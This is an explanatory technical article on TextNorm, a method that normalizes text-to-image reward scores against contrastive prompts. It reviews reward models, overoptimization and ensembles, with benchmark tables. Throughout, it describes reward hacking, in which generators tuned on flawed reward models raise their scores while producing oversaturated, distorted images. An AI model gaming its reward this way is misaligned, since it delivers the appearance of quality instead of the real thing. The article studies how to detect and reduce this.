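# TextNorm: using contrasting prompts to reduce reward hacking in text-to-image models

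## How image reward models work and how optimizing them goes wrong

TextNorm is a method for correcting the scores that software assigns to computer-generated images. When developers train an image generator to earn high scores, after a while the scores keep rising but the images get worse. *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) introduced TextNorm to address this problem.

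The TextNorm experiments used Stable Diffusion v2.1, a text-to-image diffusion model. During training, the model receives pictures with varying amounts of random noise added and learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, and the user's text (the prompt) steers each step. According to *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), diffusion models and the closely related flow-matching models dominate high-quality image generation.

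Training a text-to-image model on captioned pictures is not enough to make it produce what people want. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, attribute this to training data that are noisy and unlike the prompts real users write. Some of the resulting faults, such as drawing the wrong number of objects, concern text-image alignment, meaning how well an image shows what its prompt says. Others, such as duplicated limbs, concern image quality, meaning how realistic and well formed an image is regardless of its prompt. People spot these faults easily, but asking them about every image is slow and expensive. Developers therefore train a reward model to predict human judgment by giving an image and its prompt a single score.

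Developers use the reward model's score in three main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the generator makes n images for a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the generator further on a fixed set of its own high-scoring images. In reinforcement learning, the generator repeatedly makes new images, the reward model scores them, and the developer updates the generator to make images like the high-scoring ones more likely.

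### Four reward models

Kim and colleagues compare TextNorm with four reward models from 2021 to 2023. The oldest is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, another does the same for a text, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two lists (how nearly they point in the same direction). Each training step compares every image with every text in a batch of N pairs, then raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. Most false pairs in a random batch are obvious mismatches, such as a photo of a dog with a caption about a bridge, so the networks seldom have to learn to distinguish two dogs from three.

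*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) connects an existing image network to language by training a smaller network of 188 million parameters and leaving the image network unchanged. The training data were 129 million images with captions, some of them machine-written. Training includes a CLIP-like comparison of true and false image-text pairs, and a yes-or-no task of judging whether a text matches an image, which uses false pairs chosen to be hard to tell from true ones. Neither CLIP nor BLIP-2 was trained on people's opinions of generated images.

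Xu and colleagues collected such opinions on prompts and images from DiffusionDB, a public collection of what real users had typed and received. Annotators recruited through a data-labelling company ranked four to nine images per prompt, which after two months gave 136,892 compared pairs over 8,878 prompts. The resulting reward model, ImageReward, is BLIP (the predecessor of BLIP-2) with a small added network that outputs the score f. For a pair in which people ranked image a above image b, the training loss is −log σ(f(a) − f(b)), where σ is an increasing function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss therefore shrinks as the preferred image's score rises relative to the other's. On prompts kept out of training, ImageReward ordered pairs as people had 65.1% of the time, against 54.8% for CLIP. Annotators agreed with one another at about the same rate, 65.3%.

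In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected preferences from real users through a web app. A user typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked the better one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one. The training set holds 583,747 of these judgments, covering 37,523 prompts from 4,375 users. Kirstain and colleagues used them to further train a large version of CLIP, producing PickScore. PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 60.8% for the same CLIP model without the extra training. The human "experts", who were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the user had in mind, reached 68.0%. The researchers also noticed that PickScore often favoured prettier images than CLIP did, and that these were sometimes less faithful to the prompt.

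Reward models have since shifted to much larger vision-language models, according to Liu and colleagues. *HPSv3* (2025) also adds real photographs and images from newer generators to an older preference dataset that lacked both.

### Reward hacking and overoptimization

Every reward model approximates human judgment imperfectly. Reward hacking means raising the model's score by exploiting its flaws while the images get worse by human judgment. Kim and colleagues use the term "overoptimization" for optimizing a reward past the point where human judgment of the results improves. For example, in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned a generator on CLIP alone. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, but two reward models trained on human preferences and not used in the tuning scored the new images 2.8% and 4.4% lower than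 the old ones.

Researchers first measured overoptimization in language models. Measuring it directly would require human judgments throughout training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimized a language model against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell under both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

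They measured how far optimization had moved the language model with the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, here the model's outputs before and after. With d for its square root, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd) under best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) under reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the reward model. The first curve is a parabola. It peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at zero at twice that distance, so a developer who goes twice as far as the best point has gained nothing. Gao and colleagues settled on this form with data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

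The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the fine-tuned model's output distribution moves away from the original model's. In these experiments it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their settings. More preference data did help. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out that the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed. Adding data therefore increases the gain slowly, and where data are the limit, doubling the gain means raising M to its fourth power.

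Aouad and colleagues also experimented on language models, but image generators show similarly slow returns. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tuned an image generator with reward models trained on different numbers of human votes, alongside separate checks of prompt content. Increasing the votes from 10,000 to 100,000 raised the tuned generator's win rate over the original from 0.537 to 0.607, as judged by Google's Gemini-3.5-flash. Increasing them to about 5.6 million raised it only to 0.642.

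### What hacking looks like in images

Hong, Kao and colleagues compared the results of training the same generator with different rewards in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The generator, Janus-Pro, builds an image piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence, rather than by diffusion. One reward was HPS, a version of CLIP trained further on human preferences. Its dataset contains 798,000 choices over 434,000 images (*Human Preference Score v2*, 2023). Another was Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present. The third was ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

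The effects varied by reward. Optimizing for HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures with less accurate objects, and the automatic measures of its output began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Optimizing for Grounding DINO or ORM produced plain scenes with the object in the middle, which suits a reward that depends on recognizing objects. Hong and colleagues found distorted structure under every reward, including impossible tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head.

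To find out why no reward prevented this, they assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible artifacts, and measured the fraction of pairs in which each reward model scored the clean image higher. A tie counts as half, so guessing would give 0.50.

| Reward model | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |
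| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |

HPS did little better than chance, and Aesthetic Score, which predicts how attractive an image is, did worse than chance. Grounding DINO and ORM mostly returned ties because they still counted a mangled chair as a chair. ImageReward was the best of the existing models but still got nearly a third of the pairs wrong. The test did not include PickScore.

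These blind spots help explain why combining rewards helped only partly. A second reward can offset a flaw in the first only if it doesn't share that flaw. Training on HPS and Grounding DINO together gave steadier gains, but the colours stayed oversaturated and the distortions remained.

The top row of the table is ArtifactReward, Hong and colleagues' own remedy. Its score is the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" to a question about unrealistic artifacts. An automatic procedure refined the question's wording on about 200 labelled images, so ArtifactReward, unlike its competitors, was tuned for this particular test. Adding it to HPS when training the larger, 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro raised realism, as rated by GPT-4o, from 0.47 to 0.66 but lowered aesthetic ratings somewhat.

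In the same ratings, training on HPS alone lowered the larger model's realism from 0.55 to 0.47 but raised that of the 1-billion-parameter version from 0.36 to 0.45, so a flawed reward can apparently still improve a weak generator.

*Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why reward optimization should harm strong generators more. It proposes that a CLIP score behaves roughly like S/√(T(S + E)), where T is the information in the prompt, S is the information the image and prompt share, and E is everything else in the image. Adding missing parts of the prompt to an image raises S and therefore the score. Once the image shows everything in the prompt, only E can grow, which lowers the score because E appears only in the denominator. With T = S = 1, an image with no extra detail scores 1, and an image with three units of extra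 detail scores 0.5. On this account, images richer than their prompts get lower scores, and ImageReward and PickScore inherit this bias from BLIP and CLIP.

To test this, Ba and colleagues had a language model enrich users' prompts and compared the images that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo made from the original and enriched prompts. The images from enriched prompts had lower average scores from CLIP (0.326 against 0.340) and ImageReward (0.914 against 0.955), while PickScore's average fell by only 0.1%. A lower score may be correct, though, because an enriched prompt can produce an image that differs from what the user asked for.

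The harm from tuning varied just as much between reward models. On GenEval, a benchmark that checks images for the requested objects, counts, colours and positions, the untuned generator scored 0.69. Tuning on CLIP made training collapse, and the score fell to 0.13. Tuning on PickScore gave 0.66, with distorted colours, and tuning on ImageReward gave 0.70. The evidence is therefore strong against using CLIP as a reward and much weaker against using the other two, although GenEval would not detect a loss of rich detail.

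Results from October 2026 are less favorable to PickScore. Ban and colleagues tuned FLUX.2-dev, a generator with 32 billion parameters, in two separate runs, one using PickScore and the other using their own reward model, which is based on millions of votes. Both times the reward kept rising while the images stopped improving and then got worse. With Gemini-3.5-flash again as judge, even the best of five saved versions won 0.461 of comparisons with the untuned generator after PickScore tuning and 0.507 after tuning on the newer reward. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the order was reversed (0.517 and 0.417), so neither reward produced a dependable gain. On another generator, Ideogram-4, both runs did clearly worse than the original, even with an added reward for legible text.

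Adding checks of prompt content to the reward helped, but some reward hacks remained. Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of a FLUX.2-dev model tuned with this reward. Two faults kept recurring: unrequested garbled text, and photorealism where the prompt specified another style, such as a storybook illustration.

### When to trust a high score

A reward model's score doesn't show whether it is reliable. Kim and colleagues give an example with two images for the prompt "an apple and a deer". ImageReward scored the image that annotators had labelled bad higher (1.453) than the one they had labelled good (0.800).

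Part of the trouble comes from how reward models are trained. ImageReward's loss depends only on the difference between two images' scores for the same prompt, so adding 10 to every score for that prompt would leave the loss unchanged. PickScore's training also compares two images under one prompt. Kirstain and colleagues tried adding mismatched examples from the same batch, as in CLIP's training, but left them out because they made PickScore less accurate at predicting preferences. Because preference training compares images only under the same prompt, it doesn't directly teach a reward model which of two prompts suits an image better.

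Kim and colleagues decide whether to trust an image's high score by comparing it with the scores the same image gets under contrasting prompts. If an image scores almost as well with "three dogs" as with the user's prompt, "two dogs", the score probably doesn't reflect the number of dogs, so TextNorm lowers it.

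## Computing the TextNorm score

TextNorm leaves the reward model unchanged. The developer prepares contrastive prompts, which are worded like the original but mean something different. The reward model scores the image against the original prompt and each contrastive prompt, and a formula turns these scores into a normalized reward between 0 and 1. A developer who uses several reward models then combines their normalized rewards.

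### Writing the contrastive prompts

A fixed rule is often enough to generate contrasting prompts for a simple prompt. Given "two dogs", the rule keeps the object and changes the number. Such rules are predictable and take little compute, but each covers only one kind of error, and an image generated from a prompt like "Greek statue of a man tripping over a cat" can be wrong in many ways.

For more complex prompts, Kim and colleagues use GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to write the contrastive prompts. They first assign the prompt to one or more of eight categories: text, style, composition, counting, creative, location, colours and spatial relations. "A black colored car", for instance, belongs to both colours and counting. They then show GPT-4 sample prompts from those categories, each with contrastive prompts that reflect common mistakes of image generators.

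For "Four cars on the street", the contrasting prompts are the same sentence with two, three, five and six cars. For "An umbrella on top of a spoon", they include "An umbrella on the left of a spoon" and "A spoon". For a sign that should say "Diffusion", one contrasting prompt misspells the word as "Difision".

Other sample prompts differ more from the original. None of the 20 contrastive prompts for "a glowing mushroom in the forest" mentions a mushroom; one is "a luminous firefly in the night sky". These prompts would do little to help detect an image whose mushroom doesn't glow. GPT-4 may have written prompts closer to the original for the experiments, and Kim and colleagues have released the sets they used.

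Ideally, the comparison would include every prompt with a different meaning, but there are infinitely many. Kim and colleagues assume that a prompt unlike the original in both wording and meaning will score so low that leaving it out barely changes the result. For instance, a picture of dogs should score low with the prompt "describe a colorful abstract painting". The researchers tested this assumption by comparing random prompts with chosen ones, as the next section describes.

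### From raw scores to a normalized reward

Let r₀ be the image's score with the original prompt and r₁ to rₘ its scores with the m contrastive prompts. The normalized reward is

s = exp(r₀/τ) / [exp(r₀/τ) + exp(r₁/τ) + … + exp(rₘ/τ)],

where τ is the temperature. This is the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If all the prompts score the same, s is 1/(m + 1). As the original prompt pulls ahead of the others, s approaches 1. Lowering the temperature magnifies the differences between scores.

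Kim and colleagues report scores for two images on the prompt "a deer and an orange" and four contrastive prompts. They present the two images as a case where other reward models agree with people better than PickScore does.

| Prompt | ImageReward, image A | ImageReward, image B | PickScore, image A | PickScore, image B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a deer and an orange | 1.750 | 0.377 | 0.232 | 0.228 |
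| a deer | −0.028 | 1.097 | 0.207 | 0.220 |
| a deer and two oranges | 0.867 | −0.906 | 0.236 | 0.222 |
| a deer-like orange | 1.454 | 0.125 | 0.221 | 0.222 |
| an orange-like deer | 1.023 | 0.225 | 0.222 | 0.224 |

The temperatures used here are illustrative, and Kim and colleagues tuned theirs only lightly. With a temperature of 1, the exponentials of image A's ImageReward scores are 5.75, 0.97, 2.38, 4.28 and 2.78, which add up to 16.17. Image A's normalized reward is 5.75/16.17, or 0.356. Image B's is 1.46/7.24, or 0.201. Image B does worse mainly because ImageReward scores it much higher with "a deer" than with the full prompt.

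The same temperature doesn't work for PickScore. All ten of its scores lie between 0.207 and 0.236, so their exponentials are nearly equal and each prompt gets about a fifth of the total. The normalized rewards are 0.202 for image A and 0.201 for image B. The range is narrow partly because of the units. Kirstain and colleagues define PickScore as a similarity times a learned multiplier, which the scores in the table seem to leave out. Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), in *CANDOR*, report average PickScores between 22 and 24, about a hundred times larger.

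A temperature of 0.01 makes up for this difference and gives 0.305 for image A and 0.311 for image B. PickScore still barely separates the images, and image B now scores slightly higher. The raw score was slightly higher for image A, but image A scores even higher with the prompt "a deer and two oranges".

### Combining reward models

Kim and colleagues combine ImageReward and PickScore. The simplest way is to average the k normalized rewards:

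s̄ = (s₁ + … + sₖ)/k.

With temperatures of 1 for ImageReward and 0.01 for PickScore, the means are 0.331 for image A and 0.256 for image B. If PickScore also had a temperature of 1, it would add almost the same amount to both means, and ImageReward alone would in effect determine the ranking.

Averaging the raw scores would have the same problem, since the two images differ by 1.373 on ImageReward and by 0.004 on PickScore. Before combining rewards, Ban and colleagues put them on a common scale by subtracting each reward's average over the current batch of images and dividing by its standard deviation. This method, however, compares images with one another and doesn't use contrastive prompts.

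The ranking can reverse when the contrastive prompts miss the relevant error. In this example, leaving out "a deer" raises ImageReward's normalized reward for image B from 0.201 to 0.343, but image A's only from 0.356 to 0.379. PickScore's normalized rewards become 0.361 for image B and 0.313 for image A. The means of the two models' rewards are then 0.352 for image B and 0.346 for image A, so image B ranks higher.

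Kim and colleagues' second way of combining reward models subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

s̄ − λ · [(s₁ − s̄)² + … + (sₖ − s̄)²]/k.

The term after λ is the variance of the normalized rewards, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 1, image A's score falls from 0.331 to 0.330 and image B's from 0.256 to 0.253. The effect is small because the variance of two numbers that differ by about 0.1 is about 0.003. With λ = 10, the scores would be 0.324 and 0.226. Kim and colleagues used the plain mean for prompts that combine two objects, like this one. They applied the penalty when scoring images for counting prompts and for a mixed set of prompts.

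With two reward models, the penalty limits how much an optimizer can gain by exploiting one of them. Raising one model's normalized reward increases the combined score only until that reward exceeds the other's by 1/λ. Raising it further lowers the combined score. With λ = 10, for example, an optimizer gains nothing by pushing one normalized reward more than 0.1 above the other. The drawback is that the penalty also applies when one model correctly recognizes a good image and the other doesn't.

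Work on language models used similar ensembles at about the same time. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random starting points. They compared the mean, the mean minus a variance penalty, and the lowest of the five scores. The mean offers limited protection because one model's inflated score can still raise it. In best-of-n sampling with a quarter of the training labels deliberately wrong, optimizing the mean led to overoptimization, while the other two methods avoided it. In reinforcement learning, those two also needed a small KL penalty to prevent it completely.

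In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic. Their ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because the reward models sometimes made the same mistakes. For instance, when they tuned a language model for factual accuracy, its summaries became too short even with an ensemble. Ensembles worked better when their members differed in the first stage of training as well as in the later training on preferences.

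ImageReward and PickScore are a sensible pair because they were built from different starting models and trained on different preference data. But if both models incorrectly score a contrastive prompt as a worse description of the image than the original prompt, normalizing their scores can't correct the error.

### What the formula rewards

Kim and colleagues don't derive how normalization changes the ranking of images, but it follows from their formula. Dividing s by 1 − s, taking the logarithm and multiplying by τ gives

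τ log[s/(1 − s)] = r₀ − τ log[exp(r₁/τ) + … + exp(rₘ/τ)].

The left side increases with s, so for a single reward model, ranking images by normalized reward gives the same order as ranking them by the right side. The right side is the raw reward minus a "soft maximum" of the contrastive scores. This soft maximum lies between the highest contrastive score and that score plus τ log m. At a very low temperature, images are ranked by how far the original prompt's score exceeds the highest contrastive score, and at a very high temperature, by how far it exceeds the average contrastive score.

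For image A, ImageReward's raw score of 1.750 minus a soft maximum of 2.343 gives −0.593. For image B, 0.377 minus 1.755 gives −1.378.

Any part of the reward that depends only on the image cancels out of the TextNorm score. For example, if a reward model adds a point to every brightly coloured picture, whatever the prompt, that point raises r₀ and the soft maximum equally. This removes the incentive to exploit the bias. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes likely examples: PickScore favours purple images, ImageReward favours overexposed areas, and HPSv2 favours reddish tones. Normalization removes these preferences to the extent that they are the same under every prompt.

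Results from two related methods suggest that this kind of cancellation helps in practice. Lee and colleagues studied a reward based on how accurately a generator can predict the noise added to its own image. Among images for the same GenEval prompt, this reward strongly favoured simple images (correlation with complexity −0.75) and ranked a correct image above an incorrect one only 48% of the time. They then compared the generator's error when given the prompt to its error when given an empty prompt, so that difficulty due to the image alone would cancel. The correlation with complexity shrank to 0.12, and correct rankings rose to 60%. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the first reward lowered its GenEval score from 0.687 to 0.474, while training it on the second raised the score from 0.687 to 0.706.

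Shen and colleagues used HPS to score each image with two versions of the prompt, one with added words for a wanted quality and one with added words for an unwanted quality, and used the difference as the reward. Human raters judged 29.4% of images from the generator tuned with this reward excellent overall, compared with 5.3% for the untuned generator and 3.9% for a generator tuned the same way on the plain HPS score. The average HPS score rose with the plain reward but didn't change with the new one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cancellation, because the added words also steered training toward specific qualities such as realism.

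The cancellation also discards some of the information about image quality in a reward model's score, because part of it depends only on the image. If two images score higher with the original prompt than with the contrastive prompts by the same margin, TextNorm rates them equally, even if one has cleaner hands or sharper detail. This may contribute to the loss of image quality in some of the fine-tuning experiments described later. Shen and colleagues' method suggests including image quality among the differences between the prompts as a remedy.

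Normalization doesn't remove some biases. If a reward model scores cluttered pictures higher only when the prompt contains a large number, the bias affects some prompts more than others, so it doesn't cancel. An optimizer can also raise the normalized reward by making the image fit the contrastive prompts worse, without making it fit the original prompt better.

A part of the reward that depends only on the prompt does not disappear either. Preference training leaves this part undetermined, so a reward model could give every image a much higher score with "three dogs" than with other prompts. If "three dogs" were the only contrastive prompt, this would shift the comparison equally for every image and leave the ranking unchanged. With several contrastive prompts, "three dogs" would dominate the soft maximum, and the others would hardly affect the score. Eisenstein and colleagues countered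 this in their own reward models by adding a term to the training loss that kept scores near zero.

TextNorm also depends on how well the reward model distinguishes between prompts for the same image. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving reward models an image with one correct and one incorrect description, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

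| Difference between the descriptions | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Added object or attribute | 96.1% | 81.6% |
| Replaced object or attribute | 88.4% | 80.6% |
| Attributes swapped between objects | 83.9% | 64.9% |
| Spatial relation (CVBench) | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| Position (WhatsUp) | 52.0% | 50.6% |
| Number of objects (CVBench) | 55.6% | 52.8% |
| Number of objects (CountBench) | 63.4% | 73.8% |

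Both models usually detect a wrong object, but their accuracy on position is close to chance, and combining them in an ensemble is unlikely to fix that. Good contrastive prompts such as "An umbrella on the left of a spoon" are of little use if the reward model can't distinguish left from right. However, these results don't quite test TextNorm. A model that always scores "five" above "four" would get half of such comparisons wrong, but the difference between its two scores could still be larger for images that show five objects.

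Finally, the normalized reward can't exceed 1, so further increases in the raw reward have less and less effect. With a temperature of 1 and fixed contrastive scores, raising r₀ by one point increases s from 0.50 to 0.73, but if s starts at 0.95, the same change raises it only to 0.98. This limit matters in an ensemble, where it keeps one model's very high score from dominating the others, and in fine-tuning methods that use the size of the reward. It doesn't change which image scores highest under a single reward model.

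### In what sense the score measures confidence

Kim and colleagues describe the comparison between prompts as a measure of the reward model's confidence. They cite *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which covers classifiers that assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes, using softmax to give each class a probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel asked whether the highest probability can be used to detect when the classifier is wrong.

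A classifier's probabilities are only a relative guide to whether its answers are correct. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, a randomly chosen correct classification had a higher probability than a randomly chosen error 93% of the time, but the average probability for errors was 80%. A classifier for handwritten digits assigned an average probability of 91% to its predictions on images of random noise.

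TextNorm treats the prompts as if they were classes, which makes the result even harder to read as a probability. Contrastive prompts don't always exclude one another. For example, a picture of a deer and an orange is also a picture of a deer. The score also depends on the number of contrastive prompts. If every prompt scores the same, the normalized reward is 0.33 with two contrastive prompts and 0.05 with twenty. Comparing two images for the same prompt is therefore safer than comparing scores across prompts.

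Kim and colleagues also call their rewards "confidence-calibrated". "Confidence" here is best understood as how much higher the reward model scores an image with the original prompt than with the listed alternatives. If the rewards were calibrated in the usual sense, people would judge about 70% of the images with a score of 0.7 to be good. The paper doesn't report a calibration error, the standard measure of how far scores depart from this ideal.

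### Computing cost

With m contrastive prompts and k reward models, each image needs k(m + 1) scores instead of one. The deer example needs ten, and twenty contrastive prompts with two reward models would need 42. Kim and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments generated 256 images per iteration, which at 42 scores per image would require 10,752 scores per iteration. Using GPT-4 adds little computation, because it writes the contrastive prompts once for each original prompt and the developer can reuse them for every image.

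The actual amount of computation depends on the reward model. PickScore encodes images and texts separately, so it can encode each image once, store the encoded prompts, and compare the two with little computation. ImageReward combines image and text features before producing a score, as Xu and colleagues describe, so it has to repeat that step for every prompt.

Su and colleagues make the comparison while training the reward model. They added about 37,000 examples, each pairing one image with a correct and an incorrect description, to roughly 120,000 ordinary preference pairs. The resulting model needs to compute only one score per image. When it selected the best of 50 images from the generator SD-Turbo, 64.5% of its selections passed GenEval's checks, compared with 62.4% for the next-best reward model they tested. Their approach requires training a new reward model, whereas TextNorm works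 with existing ones.

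## Checking the score against human labels

Before optimizing anything with TextNorm, Kim and colleagues checked whether it separates good images from bad ones better than raw rewards do. A reward model that misranks ordinary images guides optimization poorly. However, good agreement with human labels doesn't guarantee resistance to reward hacking, because optimization can produce images unlike any that people labelled.

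### The TIA2 benchmark

To check the score against human labels, the researchers built TIA2 (Text-Image Alignment Assessment), a benchmark of 550 prompts in three sets. The comprehensive set has 100 varied prompts from existing collections, such as "cute bee wearing chef hat colored pencil art". The counting set has 150 prompts, which combine each of 25 kinds of object with each number from one to six. The composition set has 300 prompts, one for each possible pair of those 25 kinds, such as a deer and a truck.

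Stable Diffusion v2.1 generated 50 images for each prompt, or 27,500 in all. Three annotators labelled each image good or bad, or skipped it if they couldn't decide. An image counts as good if at least two of them called it good, and as bad otherwise. Annotators were instructed to judge text-image alignment, and to mark an image down for poor quality only if the quality affected alignment. A reward model can therefore do well on TIA2 while ignoring many flaws in image quality.

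About 42% of the images are good, but the share varies widely with the type of prompt. In the comprehensive set it is 91% for prompts about colours, 14% for prompts about spatial relations, and 0.4% for prompts for images containing written words.

### Measuring agreement

The main measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen good image outscores a randomly chosen bad one. Suppose five images for one prompt, from highest score to lowest, are good, bad, good, good and bad. They form six pairs of one good and one bad image. The top image outscores both bad ones, and the other two good images each outscore only the last, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. Guessing would give 0.5 on average. Kim and colleagues compute AUROC separately for each prompt and then average, which suits TextNorm because its scores aren't comparable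 across prompts.

AUROC weights every pair equally, wherever it falls in the ranking. Measures based on precision (the share of good images among those ranked so far) give more weight to mistakes near the top, as McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. Those mistakes matter most here, because best-of-n sampling and fine-tuning both favour the highest-scoring images. Kim and colleagues therefore also report average precision among the top k images, or AP@k. In the example, precision is 1/1 at the first good image, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third, so AP@5 is their mean, 0.81.

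Definitions of AP@k differ in how they treat good images outside the top k. One version divides by the number of good images within the top k. If the only good image in the top k is ranked first, the score is 1.0, and moving another good image from outside the top k into fifth place lowers it to 0.7. *INQUIRE* (2024), a benchmark for finding nature photographs from text, avoids this drop by dividing by k or the total number of good images, whichever is smaller.

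Kim and colleagues don't say which version they use, and the choice changes what counts as a good result. For a prompt with 21 good images out of 50, a random order gives an average AP@5 of about 0.59 with the first version. *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings* (Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk, 2025) derives a formula that gives 0.28 for the second. The published numbers fit the first version better. On the counting prompts, BLIP-2 ranks images only slightly better than chance by AUROC (0.565), yet its AP@5 is 0.570. An AP@5 of 0.6 in the results below is therefore probably little better than guessing.

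### Results on the three sets

TextNorm here means the ensemble of ImageReward and PickScore, with both rewards normalized.

| Reward | Comprehensive, AUROC | Comprehensive, AP@5 | Counting, AUROC | Counting, AP@5 | Composition, AUROC | Composition, AP@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.595 | 0.622 | 0.717 | 0.737 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.683 | 0.648 | 0.565 | 0.570 | 0.613 | 0.579 |
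| ImageReward | 0.761 | 0.755 | 0.657 | 0.611 | 0.774 | 0.785 |
| PickScore | 0.747 | 0.779 | 0.731 | 0.711 | 0.785 | 0.848 |
| TextNorm | 0.788 | 0.841 | 0.807 | 0.877 | 0.844 | 0.944 |

TextNorm has the highest value in every column. Its lead is largest on the counting prompts, where AUROC rises from PickScore's 0.731 to 0.807 and AP@5 from 0.711 to 0.877. On the comprehensive set, AUROC rises only from ImageReward's 0.761 to 0.788. Kim and colleagues also correlated the scores with the average of the three annotators' labels, which keeps some of the information that a majority vote discards. By that measure, TextNorm barely improves on ImageReward on the comprehensive set, with a rank correlation of 0.372 compared with 0.361.

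The difference probably arises because errors in the counting and composition sets are easy to predict. An image for "four deer" usually fails by showing the wrong number of deer, which a contrastive prompt can describe exactly. An image of a bee in a chef's hat can fail in many more ways.

### Normalization and the ensemble

Because TextNorm combines two reward models, comparing it with single models doesn't show how much normalization contributes. Kim and colleagues therefore started with PickScore and added the parts one at a time. Their second measure in this test, AUPRC, is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to average precision over all 50 images.

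| Method | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore alone | 0.764 | 0.669 |
| PickScore normalized with random prompts | 0.641 | 0.540 |
| PickScore normalized with GPT-4's prompts | 0.780 | 0.704 |
| The same, with the ensemble added | 0.822 | 0.752 |

Normalizing PickScore with GPT-4's prompts raises AUROC by 0.016, and adding the ensemble raises it by another 0.042. The AUPRC gains are closer, at 0.035 and 0.048, so normalization helps more near the top of the ranking. Kim and colleagues don't report an ensemble without normalization, so some of the ensemble's gain might come simply from combining two reward models, which a developer could do without contrastive prompts.

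Random prompts make PickScore much worse. Kim and colleagues take this as support for their assumption that prompts unlike the original in both wording and meaning hardly affect the score. The experiment shows that such prompts can't replace well-chosen ones, but a more direct test of the assumption would add random prompts to GPT-4's list and see whether the ranking changes.

The effect of normalization is clearer in the results for individual counting prompts. The table below shows the published AUROC values, averaged by the number of objects requested.

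| Objects requested | ImageReward | PickScore | TextNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Two | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Three | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Four | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Five | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Six | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

For five or six objects, both raw rewards do little better than guessing, while TextNorm reaches 0.78 and 0.76. Averaging two nearly uninformative scores is unlikely to produce such a gain, so most of it probably comes from normalization. ImageReward and PickScore apparently respond to the number of objects, but other features of the image hide this response in their raw scores. This fits the earlier caution that a reward model can fail Su and colleagues' counting test and still provide useful differences between images.

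By contrast, when the prompt asks for one object, TextNorm does worse than either of its members. If the contrastive prompts differ mainly in number, they can't reveal that a single object is badly drawn. Normalization would then remove the part of the raw reward that depends only on the image, which contains the only sign of the fault.

The differences are even larger on individual prompts. For "six airplanes", ImageReward has an AUROC of 0.14, PickScore 0.33 and TextNorm 0.98. For "one automobile", ImageReward has 0.94 and PickScore 1.00, but TextNorm has only 0.08, so it ranks the images almost exactly backwards.

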